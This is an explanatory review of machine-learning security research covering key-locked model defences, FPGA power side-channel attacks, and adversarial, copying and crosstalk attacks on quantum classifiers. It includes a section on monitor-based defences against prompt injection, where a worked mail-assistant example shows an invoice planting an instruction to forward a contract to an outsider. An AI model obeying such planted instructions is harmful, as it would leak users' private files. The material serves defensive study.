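The developer adds LymphNode to a network after training. It disturbs the network's internal values with a fixed pattern of noise, calculated, as in an evasion attack, to cause as many errors as possible for unauthorised users. An authorised program hides a 32-bit key in each photograph, and the network cancels the noise when it detects the key.

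LymphNode reads a 32-bit key from 32 of the values that the network's first layer computes from the photograph. For each value, it ignores the sign, multiplies by 64, rounds down, and records a 1 if the result is odd or a 0 if it is even. A value of 0.40 becomes 25 and gives a 1, while 0.41 becomes 26 and gives a 0. Changes this small are invisible in the photograph. An ordinary photograph has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching all 32 bits. At the 5,875 images a second that the protected network handled on a laptop, an attacker guessing at random would need about eight and a half days, on average, to get one image accepted.

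ResNet-18 labelled 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with the key and 13.6% without it, which is little better than guessing, when noise was added to 60% of the channels in one layer (each channel responds to one learned pattern). When noise was added to 20% of the channels, users without the key still got 88.6% accuracy, so the defence needs a lot of noise to work. In a separate test of copying, an attacker who made 50,000 queries without the key produced a copy with only 15% accuracy. The defence added about a millisecond to each answer.

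Pei and colleagues also tested two ways of getting around the key. In the first, an attacker had intercepted 500 photographs, each with and without the key, and tried to learn to add it to new ones. Averaging the differences never worked, and neither did training a neural network to imitate them. But each value in the first layer depends only on a small patch of the photograph, so an attacker could try to locate the patches that carry the key in one accepted photograph and paste them into others. Neither test covers this attack.

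In the second test, the attacker had the parameters and a tenth of the training data, and retrained the network to undo the damage. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had recovered to only 52%. However, this attacker did not know how LymphNode worked, and one who did could look for the noise and delete it. Pei and colleagues concede that unrestricted write access to the parameters could let an attacker bypass the defence, and suggest adding hardware checks against tampering. A phone's owner may well have such access, so the key is only as secure as the hardware or software that protects the parameter file.

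Authorised users can lose access too, because image compression can erase the key. With strong JPEG compression, 14% of authorised photographs failed the check even after 50 rounds of adjusting the key to survive compression.

### Power leaks between customers on one chip

An attacker may also learn what a model is processing without querying it or touching its files. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) studied field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure for their own programs. Two customers can use separate regions of one chip, but both regions draw on the same power supply.

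The chip stores each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, as eight bits. The Hamming weight is the number of those bits that are 1s. For example, 127 (01111111) has a weight of 7, while 128 (10000000) has a weight of 1. Multiplying a number with more 1s causes more switching in the circuit, which draws more current and briefly lowers the voltage. In the attacker's region, a signal runs along a chain of components and slows down when the voltage drops. The attacker can time this signal to estimate the Hamming weight of each pixel in the victim's photograph. These estimates form a strange picture with only nine shades, but a classifier trained on such pictures can often recognise the subject.

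Etim and colleagues first tested this in software, using exact Hamming weights for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A VGG-19 classifier identified 63.6% of the photographs from these weights, compared with 72.4% when the same architecture received the photographs themselves. They then took measurements from an actual chip for nine photographs. The best of seven trained classifiers identified four, and none identified any of the three low-contrast ones.

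The conditions of the hardware test favoured the attacker. The victim's circuit ran a single filter from the first layer of a network, at no more than a quarter of the usual clock speed, with an amplified signal and no other customers on the chip. Measuring one photograph took about 33 minutes. Amazon still assigns each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time, so the attack does not yet work there in this form. Keeping customers on separate chips is the most direct protection, though it leaves hardware idle, and Etim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which power signals crossed between supposedly isolated partitions. Retraining the model would not stop the leak, because it comes from arithmetic on the photograph before the network has recognised anything.

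They also tried disguising the photographs. Before processing, the victim's circuit replaced each brightness value with one that had a different Hamming weight and was at most 30, 60 or 90 levels away. It used the same table for every photograph. The accuracies below are for the 90-level version, in software. An attacker who knows about the defence can apply the table to training photographs and retrain, and the last column gives the accuracies for that case.

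| Architecture | Victim, original photographs | Victim, disguised photographs | Attacker before retraining | Attacker after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 5.8% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet V3 | 74.1% | 14.4% | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 84.1% | 49.8% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

With every architecture, the attacker identified the disguised photographs better than the victim did. Retraining the victim's model on them might restore some of its accuracy, but the test did not include this. The 30-level version harmed the victim less but barely affected the attacker.

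The replacement rule was badly suited to its purpose because it changed each pixel's brightness, which the victim needs, by nearly the full limit, but changed the Hamming weight, which the attacker sees, by only one. Replacing 128 with 127 would change the brightness by one and the Hamming weight by six, and Etim and colleagues suggest testing a rule of that kind. They claim no security against an adaptive attacker, since anyone can reconstruct a fixed table and train on its results. They expect a secret, random change for each photograph to hold up better.

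### Code that decides what a language model may do

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. If it reads a message that contains a command, nothing in its architecture guarantees that it will treat the command as data. Prompt injection exploits this, and the damage can be serious when the model has access to someone's mail or files. Training and filtering have not reliably stopped adaptive attacks, so some designers assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the harm that can follow.

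Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, describes a design in which the model can write anything, but a separate program, the monitor, chooses the task and decides whether an action goes ahead. The monitor does not judge the wording of a text. It considers only where the text came from. The operator's instructions have the highest trust level, followed by the user's request, then documents, then web pages and the results of tools. The monitor applies five rules:

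1. A result based on several inputs gets the lowest of their levels.
2. Only a separate authorisation, which no text can forge, can raise a level.
3. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it reach a set level.
4. Stored results keep their level.
5. The task comes from the instruction with the highest level.

A mail assistant can illustrate how these rules work together, though Shkolnikov did not test one. Suppose a firm instructs the assistant to summarise new mail and requires at least the user's level for sending or forwarding anything. An employee, Anna, asks for today's summary. One message is an invoice from an attacker, containing an instruction to forward her latest contract to an outside address.

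1. The mail program gives the invoice the document level because it came from the inbox. The invoice may claim to be from the firm's own IT department, but this does not affect its level.
2. The monitor takes the task from the firm's instruction, which has the highest level. The task is to write a summary.
3. The model rewrites the invoice as plain statements of fact, a step meant to remove commands. Suppose it fails to remove the attacker's line.
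4. The model is fooled and proposes forwarding the contract. The attacker's line controls this proposal, so the proposal has the document level.
5. Forwarding requires the user's level, so the monitor refuses. If the model saved the proposal as a note and returned to it later, the note would still have the document level, and the monitor would refuse again.

If Anna had asked the assistant to forward the invoice to the accounts department, her request would have controlled the action and the monitor would have allowed it. Shkolnikov also describes a version that gives text the user pastes a lower level than the request itself, so that a hostile message Anna pasted in would not have her authority.

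### What Shkolnikov proved and what he measured

Because there are only a few trust levels, a program can check the rules exhaustively. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 arrangements of inputs and found none in which a low-level input changed the task or triggered an action. The result extends to longer chains of inputs because a chain takes the lowest trust level among its inputs, so adding an input can never raise that level. The proof does not depend on how the language model behaves, so it holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, and even if the supplier trained the model to misbehave.

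The proof assumes that the mail program labels inputs correctly, that the monitor works as designed, and that every action passes through the monitor. If a calendar plug-in could send invitations directly, the proof would not cover them. The firm also has to choose sensible levels. If it wants the assistant to answer routine mail without being asked, it must let documents trigger replies, which means an attacker's message could trigger one too.

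The text of the answer has no such guarantee. The design includes two measures to protect it, rewriting untrusted inputs and marking each block of text with its source, but the model itself carries out both and can fail. Shkolnikov tested them with Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model. With these measures, the model resisted 94% of new attacks, up from 27%. In one of the eight failures, the model wrote a haiku about two characters, as the attacker had asked, instead of summarising their relationship.

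Shkolnikov then had a different model revise its attacks against the defence. In two tests, the model attacked a single channel, once with inside knowledge and once with only the outputs. The assistant resisted in 87% of these 30 scenarios, but with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. None of the 12 attempts to trigger an action succeeded, which is consistent with the proof. Shkolnikov regards surviving its author's attacks as a minimum standard for a defence and asks other researchers to try to break this one.

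The effect on usefulness is also uncertain. The paper reports a loss of about 4% in the quality of ordinary answers, based on 30 tasks. The accuracy figures correspond to 23 correct answers without the defence and 22 with it, a difference of one task. A larger test could find no loss or a much bigger one. The defence also needs an extra call to the model for each untrusted source, which makes answers more expensive.

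### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes it as a "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans from the user's request and another reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. If a user asks the assistant to forward an invoice to accounts, the planning model fixes the steps before either model opens the invoice, so text in the invoice cannot add a step.

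It could still supply bad data for a step, such as a false address. CaMeL therefore also controls how data may flow between tools. For example, a rule could forbid sending a contract to an address that came from a message. According to Shkolnikov, CaMeL's proof covers the assistant's use of tools, while the monitor's proof covers every channel the model reads.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public collection of assistant tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that it was substantially more secure there than three simpler defences: restricting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The loss of usefulness was modest by comparison. Some loss is hard to avoid in this kind of design, because a planner without access to a message cannot work out the steps for a request such as "do what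 this message asks".

Applications with several assistants are harder to protect. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how a hostile instruction in a database can pass from one assistant to another. Shkolnikov's fourth rule would help only if the text kept its trust level when it was passed on and the second assistant's monitor enforced that level.

### Permitted actions based on wrong answers

The monitor prevents text in the invoice from causing Anna's contract to be forwarded, but a false statement in the invoice can still get into her summary. If she reads there that a supplier has changed its bank account, she may believe it and order a payment to the attacker. Her order has the user's level, so the monitor allows it. In Shkolnikov's tests with planted false facts, the false fact stayed out of the answer in 82% of cases with the defence, up from 67% without it. The sample was too small to show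 that the defence had caused the improvement.

The monitor's proof holds for any text an attacker can write, but it covers only the actions that the text might trigger. Randomized smoothing certifies the answer itself, though only against small alterations to the input.

The same gap exists in the road-sign example. A separate component with a map can stop the car from speeding up when a sticker makes the network read a limit of 100. But if the map lists a limit of 50 and the sticker hides a temporary limit of 30, the car stays at 50. It would slow down only if the network could read the sign despite the sticker.

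## Experiments on attacking and hardening quantum classifiers

In experiments, small quantum classifiers have mostly responded to attacks and defences as classical ones do. Slight changes to the input fool them, adversarial training helps against the attack used in training, and a customer can make a rough copy of a hosted model with a few hundred queries. The evidence is more limited than for classical models. Most of it comes from simulations of about ten qubits on small datasets, and in most of the evasion tests the attacker knew everything about the model.

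### Adversarial training on digits and medical scans

Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, simulated classifiers for handwritten digits on an ordinary computer. They shrank each image to 16 by 16 pixels and used amplitude encoding to fit the 256 values into eight qubits. Their classifiers told 1s from 9s with about 98% accuracy. An attacker with white-box access followed the gradient, much as in PGD, and reduced accuracy to zero in five steps.

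The experiments used the fidelity, F = |⟨ψ|φ⟩|², to measure how far an attack had moved the quantum state that represents an image. It is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. When accuracy reached zero, the average fidelity was still above 0.73. In a related test, three attack steps left a fidelity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 16%. An attacker who could only rotate each qubit separately did worse. After six steps, accuracy was still 14%, even though the fidelity had fallen to 0.2.

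Lu and colleagues then tried adversarial training. In each pass through 20,000 images, they attacked the current classifier and trained it on both the original and altered images. Its final accuracy was above 98% on both original and altered test images. But the test attack used the same method as the training attack, and they warn that the classifier performs less well against other methods. They also expect adversarial training to protect a quantum classifier better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, because of gradient masking.

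Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, ran a similar test on hardware. They used ten qubits on a 36-qubit chip to tell medical scans of hands from scans of breasts, again at 16 by 16 pixels. Amplitude encoding would have required a complicated starting state, so they spread the pixel values over 26 layers of rotation gates and added a trainable angle to each value. After training on 500 scans, the classifier labelled 97% of 100 test scans correctly. The team then used an ordinary computer to calculate how to alter each test scan, and the classifier on the chip mislabelled all the altered scans.

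The team also classified quantum states that the chip itself had produced, which a classical classifier cannot take directly as input. Adding small rotations while the chip prepared the states caused the classifier to misclassify 15 of 20 states.

For adversarial training, Ren and colleagues reset the classifier and trained it on equal numbers of original and altered scans. After about 25 epochs, accuracy on both was close to 100%. The output for one altered hand scan changed from −0.26 ("breast") to 0.18 ("hand"). However, the altered scans came from attacks on the original classifier, which had a different set of angles, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how the retrained classifier would do against a fresh attack. Lu and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect because they renewed the attack in every epoch.

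### Encodings and circuit depth

Nowmi and colleagues compared angle and amplitude encoding in simulated nine-qubit circuits of 2 to 50 layers. Their classifiers sorted handwritten digits into ten classes and Android malware from the AZ-Class dataset into 23. They compressed each input to nine numbers (one per qubit) for angle encoding and to 512 for amplitude encoding. A classical network of similar design received the uncompressed data.

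With 50 layers, amplitude encoding gave the highest accuracy of the quantum models on unaltered inputs. The table shows results under PGD attacks that could change each input value by up to 0.01 or 0.10. The accuracies under attack are calculated from the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

| Model | Digits, unaltered | Digits, 0.01 | Malware, unaltered | Malware, 0.01 | Malware, 0.10 |
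|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical network | 97% | 95% | 96% | 93% | 10% |
| Angle encoding, 2 layers | 66% | 32% | 50% | 19% | 15% |
| Angle encoding, 50 layers | 77% | 25% | 32% | 4% | 1% |
| Amplitude encoding, 2 layers | 51% | 14% | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| Amplitude encoding, 50 layers | 93% | 22% | 67% | 15% | 0% |

The smaller attack hardly affected the classical network but cut every quantum model's accuracy by at least half. At 0.10, the amplitude-encoded models misclassified almost everything on both datasets. Nowmi and colleagues attribute this to how amplitude encoding loads the whole input once, before the first trainable layer, so that an alteration arrives at full strength and later layers cannot correct it.

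The quantum model did better than the classical one in a few cases. With the larger changes, the two-layer angle-encoded model labelled 15% of the malware correctly and the classical network 10%. Both accuracies are too low to be of much use, and guessing among 23 classes gives about 4%. The two kinds of model are also not fully comparable, because the quantum models worked on compressed data and a change of 0.01 may not mean the same thing for both. Because every quantum model had nine qubits, the experiment cannot test Liu and Wittek's prediction that classifiers become more fragile as qubits are added.

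The ranking was different for label flipping, an attack that gives training examples wrong labels. When Nowmi and colleagues mislabelled half of the training examples, the classical network kept about half of its accuracy, while the quantum models kept at least 79% of theirs. The researchers attribute this partly to the quantum models' lower starting accuracy, which left less to lose, and partly to the compression of the data. They say it does not show any fundamental quantum resistance.

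Low starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the 50-layer amplitude model started at 92.6% on digits and still reached about 90%, compared with 48% for the classical network. The quantum circuits may have been less able to memorise the wrong labels. If the false labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, the true label is still by far the most common for each digit, and a model that cannot memorise exceptions will tend to learn it. Nowmi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a classical network prevented from memorising its data would do about as well.

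### Noise as a defence

Some researchers have proposed using the errors in today's quantum computers as protection, since this noise blurs the effect of a small alteration. But it blurs the correct answer too. The simplest kind of noise shrinks every output by the same factor. If a classifier gives 0.4 for an original image and −0.2 for an altered one, noise that reduces both to a quarter leaves 0.1 and −0.05. The signs are still opposite, so the attack still works, and an honest user needs 16 times as many shots to distinguish 0.1 from zero as reliably as 0.4.

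Real noise is less uniform, but it did not protect the chip in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Their alterations, calculated without accounting for the chip's noise, still caused a misclassification every time. Lu and colleagues found that random noise lowered accuracy gradually as the fidelity fell, whereas an attack caused a steep drop while the fidelity was still high. A classifier's behaviour under random noise therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour under attack.

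Errors also build up with depth. Nowmi and colleagues simulated noise with a strength of 1% per gate. A nine-qubit circuit with 50 layers has at least 450 gates if each layer acts once on every qubit. With a 1% chance of error per gate, only about 1% of runs would be free of errors. On digits, noise lowered the accuracy of the two-layer angle-encoded model from 66% to 59%, that of the ten-layer version from 84% to 24%, and that of the best amplitude-encoded model from 93% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

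One attack on the training data gives each chosen example the label of the class whose encoded states are furthest from its own. When the attacker relabelled half of the digits, a two-layer amplitude-encoded model labelled about 12% of images correctly without noise and about 14% with noise. Noise seemed to help more when accuracy was measured relative to normal, since the model kept 78% of its normal accuracy with noise and 26% without, but its normal accuracy with noise was only 18%.

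Noise did even less against a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker teaches the model to associate with a chosen label. In the two-layer and ten-layer amplitude-encoded models, the backdoor still worked more than 95% of the time under noise when the attacker had altered at least 30% of the training examples in the chosen class. It failed in the 50-layer model, where noise had already made the classifier nearly useless. Nowmi and colleagues did not test evasion under noise because the calculations would have taken too long. They also could not explain why some backdoored models were more than twice as accurate under noise as clean ones, so the exact figures for noisy models should be read with some caution.

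### Attacks designed on classical networks

Quantum classifiers might resist alterations designed on a classical surrogate, because the two kinds of model may rely on different features of an image.

Lu and colleagues used three methods of attack to reduce the accuracy of two classical digit classifiers to 1% or less. When they gave the same altered images to a quantum classifier, its accuracy fell from 92% to between 52% and 68%. The attacks required neither a quantum computer nor knowledge of the quantum model. Part of the loss may come from the size of the alterations, which could have confused the classifier even if they had been random. In their survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026) report that the success of classical attacks on quantum models varies, often with the architecture and the encoding.

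This resistance matters only while the attacker lacks a quantum surrogate. An ordinary computer can simulate one at ten qubits, and Lu and colleagues expected alterations designed on such a surrogate to transfer much better, though they left testing this for later. *Predominant Aspects on Security for Quantum Machine Learning* (Franco, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2024) also describes theoretical work by Gong and Deng in which a single small alteration poses a risk to a whole set of quantum classifiers. With such an alteration, an attacker might not need a close copy of the target.

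### Randomized encodings, smoother circuits and a certified bound

A randomized encoding inserts randomly chosen gates when it turns an input into a quantum state. An attacker who does not know which gates were chosen cannot easily calculate which change to the input will cause a mistake. Nowmi and colleagues recommend this kind of defence but did not evaluate it, because the extra gates made the circuits much deeper and the simulations impractical. It also needs an adaptive test, because several classical defences relied on randomness to hide the gradient, and attackers got around them by averaging over many random choices.

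Lipschitz regularization instead limits how quickly the output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by δ never changes the output by more than Kδ. Suppose a gate rotates a qubit by w times the input x. The output then has the form a + b·cos(wx) + c·sin(wx) and always lies between −1 and 1, so its slope cannot exceed w. The developer can penalize large values of w during training. If the output is 0.4 and K is 2, an attacker has to change the input by at least 0.2 to flip the label. Halving K would double that distance, as long as the output stayed at 0.4, but a smoother function may fit the data less well. The method also requires an encoding with adjustable weights, which Ren and colleagues' circuit lacks because it adds its trainable angles to the pixel values instead of multiplying the two.

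Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, describe a guarantee that requires no change to the model. Let p₁ be the probability of the label that the classifier chooses and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every input state whose fidelity with the original is at least 1 − ε, where

ε = ½(√p₁ − √p₂)².

With two labels and p₁ = 0.9, ε is 0.2, so the certificate covers every state with a fidelity of 0.8 or more. With p₁ = 0.6, ε is about 0.01. The three-step attack on the digits left a fidelity of 0.92. To certify a label against a change that large, a classifier would have to give the label a probability of about 77%.

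For amplitude encoding, the bound means that an attacker has to change the vector of pixel values by at least √ε of its length, which is 45% when ε is 0.2 and 10% when ε is 0.01. The bound assumes that the label comes directly from the measurement probabilities, but Nowmi and colleagues' models first pass the measured averages through an ordinary network layer, which can amplify small differences.

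The operator can estimate the probabilities from repeated shots without knowing the circuit or its noise. The estimates need a safety margin, because 1,000 shots could easily give 0.63 when the true value is 0.60, which would raise the calculated ε from 0.010 to 0.017. With a full description of the model, the operator can use a standard optimisation method to find the exact limit instead of a conservative one. Finding the exact limit is easier than for classical networks because quantum operations are linear, although the matrices double in width with each added qubit.

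A team tested the bound on a 20-qubit superconducting processor, using data that included handwritten characters. According to Guan and Ying, the bound gave a tight and stable estimate of robustness despite the noise, and it correlated with the smallest alterations that attacks could find.

The number of circuit runs also limited the attack on real hardware in that experiment. Measuring the gradient takes two circuits for each input value, and each circuit needs its own set of shots. For 256 pixels and 1,000 shots per circuit, altering one image takes 512,000 runs. The team therefore altered only the most influential inputs. If a hosted service let an attacker measure the gradient this way, each image would take 512 queries, or more than five days at 100 queries a day. Most of the white-box results above did not need these measurements, because an ordinary computer can calculate the gradient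 of a ten-qubit model. A much larger model would be harder for an attacker to simulate, so a query limit might matter more.

### Copying a hosted quantum classifier

The attacker can avoid repeated gradient measurements by copying the model first. QuantumLeak, a method from 2024, sends each of 6,000 images to a hosted classifier three times and trains five copies on different samples of the 18,000 answers. It then combines the copies' predictions by vote. In *CopyQNN*, Fu, Zhao and Zhang (2025) found that the method worked badly when the hardware's noise changed during the day.

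On one IBM quantum computer, the rate at which one qubit gave a wrong reading fell from 1.4% to 0.9% between morning and evening. Providers also recalibrate their machines from time to time, and Franco and colleagues note that the same circuit can give erratic results at different times. On four of Fu and colleagues' tasks, only 63% to 87% of the labels collected from the hosted model were correct.

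Their method, CopyQNN, sends only 40 images, five times each over 24 hours, for a total of 200 answers. It then works as follows:

1. Measure how much the answers for each image vary between rounds, and discard the 40% of images with the least variation. This may seem backwards, but wrong labels were most common among these images.
2. Train the first part of the copy on unlabelled images from a different task, so that it learns useful features without any queries.
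3. Train a small classifier on top of it with the remaining answers.

The hosted models had four qubits and chose between two classes, such as the digits 6 and 7 or a shirt and a sneaker, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average of the results for the ten tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| QuantumLeak | 70% |
| One plain copy trained on all the answers | 74% |
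| CopyQNN, after discarding 40% of the images | 79.0% |
| CopyQNN, with no images discarded | 79.5% |

Discarding unreliable answers, which Fu and colleagues emphasise, made no difference on average. The method's advantage over QuantumLeak seems to come from its other parts, probably from training on unlabelled images. When the method discarded 40% of the images, the accuracy of its copies ranged from 64% to 99%. QuantumLeak's copies did no better than guessing on three tasks. For comparison, a hosted model for one of the digit tasks scored 97.8% in a simulation without noise. Drifting noise therefore hinders copying, but honest customers get the same wrong labels, and better hardware will reduce the noise.

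An attacker can also easily copy models of this size by solving equations, as with the classical surrogates described earlier. With amplitude encoding, each output probability is a weighted sum of products of two amplitudes. Four qubits have 16 amplitudes, which form 136 different products, so 136 well-chosen queries would determine all the weights if the outputs were exact, however many layers the circuit had. The attacker would need to know how the service turns an image into amplitudes, and noise would make the copy less precise. Ten qubits would have 524,800 products.

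A cap of 100 queries a day would delay QuantumLeak by 180 days but CopyQNN by only two. Fu and colleagues did not test a cap, but they varied the number of rounds from 2 to 40, raising the total from 80 answers to 1,600. Going from 4 rounds to 10 improved the copy's accuracy by about 9%, while going from 20 to 40 added only about 2%. A cap would therefore have to be very low to hinder this kind of copying much. Fu and colleagues argue that frequent queries could make a provider suspicious, but they did not test the attack against a detector.

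They did not test coarser outputs either. CopyQNN uses the service's probabilities to decide which images to discard, and this would be much harder if the service returned only labels. But discarding images did not improve the average result, so withholding probabilities might not protect the model much.

Nowmi and colleagues list other protections against theft, which they did not test. A developer could add dummy gates to disguise a circuit, lock it so it works correctly only with a secret key, or split it between several providers. These measures would make it harder for an insider at a quantum cloud company to read the design, but a customer who pays for correct answers could still use those answers to train a copy.

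## Experiments on shared quantum hardware

The attacks on quantum classifiers described so far used a model's inputs and answers. A customer whose circuit runs on the same chip can also attack through the shared hardware. In experiments on real processors, researchers have used one circuit to corrupt a neighbouring circuit's results and to read the state of a neighbouring qubit. The most elaborate attempt to make a classifier give wrong answers this way did not lower its accuracy. Idle qubits between customers' circuits seem to limit the disturbance from ordinary gates, but they take up much of the chip, and one reported attack worked at a much longer range.

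### How one circuit disturbs another

Crosstalk has different causes on different machines. On a superconducting chip, the qubits are small electrical circuits controlled by microwave pulses. *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices*, a review by Gicev, Harper and colleagues (2026), describes an unwanted coupling between neighbouring qubits as a dominant cause. This coupling makes one qubit's phase drift at a rate that depends on whether its neighbour is 0 or 1. Some chips have adjustable couplers that reduce this effect, but on others it continues even when both qubits are idle. Microwave pulses can also spill over onto other qubits, and in one experiment the review covers, the spillover did not generally weaken with distance.

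In a trapped-ion machine, each qubit is a charged atom, or ion, and laser beams carry out the gates. The edge of a beam reaches the next ion and performs a small part of the same operation on it. Ions further away receive far less light. Stray light from measurements can also disturb ions that are not being measured.

An attacker can cause crosstalk by repeating the gates that produce most of it. On superconducting chips, these are often CNOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is 1. *Quantum Software Security Challenges within Shared Quantum Computing Environments* (Ovaskainen, Haghparast and Mikkonen, 2025) describes an early test by Abdullah Ash-Saki and colleagues on a five-qubit IBM machine. The victim's circuit ran a small quantum search while the attacker repeated CNOT gates on connected qubits. After about 20 CNOT gates, a wrong answer became more likely than the right one.

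Training cannot remove this exposure, because it sets the angles of the victim's own gates, and the neighbour's pulses reach the physical qubits whatever those angles are. Adversarial training may make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, but crosstalk can disturb the circuit at any point. Crosstalk also carries information out of the circuit, and making the classifier less sensitive does not prevent this leakage.

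### Where customers share a chip

Most of these attacks cannot be carried out against today's commercial services. Gicev and colleagues report that cloud providers still control circuit scheduling and generally do not offer full shared access. Researchers therefore usually submit both the attacker's and the victim's circuits themselves, as one job.

The University of Osaka is a partial exception. It operates its quantum computers with OQTOPUS, open-source software that can run several users' circuits on one chip at once. Nakayama, Tsukano and colleagues (2026) report in *Buffer-Qubit-Based Quantum Circuit Allocation Method Against Crosstalk Attacks* that this feature had no protection against crosstalk attacks until they added some.

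Ovaskainen and colleagues expect other providers to start sharing chips too, because this would let them serve more paying customers. Noise keeps useful circuits small even as chips grow, so a four-qubit classifier running alone on a 156-qubit IBM processor leaves more than 97% of the qubits unused.

### A trapped-ion attack, stage by stage

In *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, Brügmann, Herr and colleagues (2026) combined several attacks against one classifier, which sorted images of four simple symbols, such as a plus sign. The team reduced each image to 16 numbers and fed them into a four-qubit circuit, which labelled 87.5% of test images correctly in simulation. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funded the project.

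The first step of the attack was to identify the victim's circuit. Each laser pulse draws power, so a record of power use over time shows when gates run and how strong they are. The team compared the victim's record with those of 24 candidate circuits, which differed in how many qubits and layers they had and how the qubits were linked. The total running time ruled out all but three candidates. Of these, the correct one had a record that differed from the victim's by 9.8 on the team's distance measure, while the other two differed by 119 and 132.

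This was an easy test because the team simulated all the power records and the correct design was among the 24 candidates. Ordinary cloud users cannot measure the power use of the control electronics, but Brügmann and colleagues consider the attack realistic for insiders, for machines on a customer's own premises, and for future services that expose such measurements.

Next, the team used PGD, the gradient-following attack described earlier, to calculate altered inputs in simulation with white-box access. They found an alteration within the permitted size that changed the prediction for 840 of 1,000 training samples. The classifier labelled about 1% of these altered samples correctly.

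Crosstalk cannot reproduce all of these alterations. On this machine, made by the Austrian company AQT, the control software carries out some rotations by adjusting the phase of later pulses. These rotations fire no laser, so no light spills over. Crosstalk can disturb only the other rotations, which are about the Y axis. When the team restricted the attack to the inputs encoded in those rotations, it succeeded on 338 of the 885 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly.

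The attacker then has to produce the alteration from outside the victim's circuit. In the team's measurements, an ion usually picked up about 1% of the rotation applied to its neighbour. To turn a victim's qubit by an extra 0.1 radians, an attacker with ions on both sides must turn each of them by about 5 radians. One gate turns an ion by at most π radians, so the attacker needs two gates on each side, timed to the right moment in the victim's circuit. The attacker also has to know the model and the image it is processing, because the team calculated a separate alteration for each image.

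For the last stage, the team ran 50 of the 338 vulnerable samples on the real machine. In simulation, the classifier had labelled all 50 correctly before the alteration and all 50 incorrectly after it. On the hardware, it labelled 32 correctly with clean inputs (an accuracy of 0.64), 28 with altered inputs (0.56) and 34 with clean inputs under induced crosstalk (0.68). The crosstalk did not lower accuracy, and with so few samples, the two extra correct answers could easily be due to chance.

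Brügmann and colleagues nevertheless call the approximation successful, based on a different measure. The classifier produces four numbers for each image, one per symbol, and picks the symbol with the largest number. The team calculated how much these numbers differed between runs, on average.

| Outputs compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Altered inputs and crosstalk, both on hardware | 0.1236 |
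| Clean inputs and crosstalk, both on hardware | 0.1270 |
| Clean and altered inputs, both on hardware | 0.1452 |
| Clean inputs on hardware, altered inputs in simulation | 0.2745 |
| Crosstalk on hardware, altered inputs in simulation | 0.2831 |
| Clean inputs on hardware and in simulation | 0.3086 |

The outputs under crosstalk were slightly closer to those for altered inputs than to those for clean inputs, as the attack intended. But the difference between the first two rows is only 0.0034, and the study gives no error bars and has no second clean run to show how much the outputs vary without an attack. Compared with the simulated attack, the crosstalk moved the outputs the wrong way, from a difference of 0.2745 to 0.2831. The machine's own noise changed the outputs by 0.3086, more than twice as much as the alterations did.

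A related test on a superconducting chip was just as hard to interpret. The team ran extra CNOT gates elsewhere on the chip while a classifier labelled 100 images. One CNOT raised accuracy from 80% to 87%, another raised it to 88%, and both together lowered it to 75%. An attacker can evidently disturb a classifier, but neither experiment shows that an attacker can control the effect.

Brügmann and colleagues recommend not letting several users share a processor at the same time, because an attacker who cannot place gates next to the victim's qubits cannot use this route. An insider could still measure the power, and against this they suggest decoy pulses, random variation in power use, or electronics that always draw the same power.

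### Buffer qubits at Osaka

If a provider wants to share a chip, it can leave idle buffer qubits between customers' circuits. Nakayama and colleagues first measured how far an attack spreads on a superconducting chip at Osaka. The attacker's circuit repeated CNOT gates, and the team measured how quickly other qubits lost information. They compared this with runs in which the other qubits waited for the same length of time without the attacker's circuit.

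There was no observable change in how quickly a 1 decays to a 0, but there was a change in dephasing, the gradual loss of the phase between a qubit's 0 and 1 parts. For one qubit next to the attacker, the dephasing time fell from 2.28 to 1.95 microseconds, so after one microsecond the qubit would keep about 60% of its phase signal instead of 64%. With a second starting state, the dephasing time fell clearly for two adjacent qubits. None of the qubits further away showed a clear change.

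The measurements cannot rule out a weaker effect on non-adjacent qubits, since all six estimates of their dephasing times were also lower under attack. The largest of these falls, from 2.20 to 1.83 microseconds, was three steps from the attacker. It is bigger than the fall from 2.28 to 1.95 microseconds but has a much larger margin of error.

Because of these results, the team changed OQTOPUS so that it reserves every free qubit adjacent to a placed circuit as a buffer. The software then looks for a part of the chip where the next circuit fits without using reserved qubits. In a test on a square-grid layout of 64 qubits, it placed 100 random circuits, each using two to five qubits, in 12 batches. In the batch that the paper shows, the circuits used 30 qubits and the buffers took the other 34, or 53.1% of the chip.

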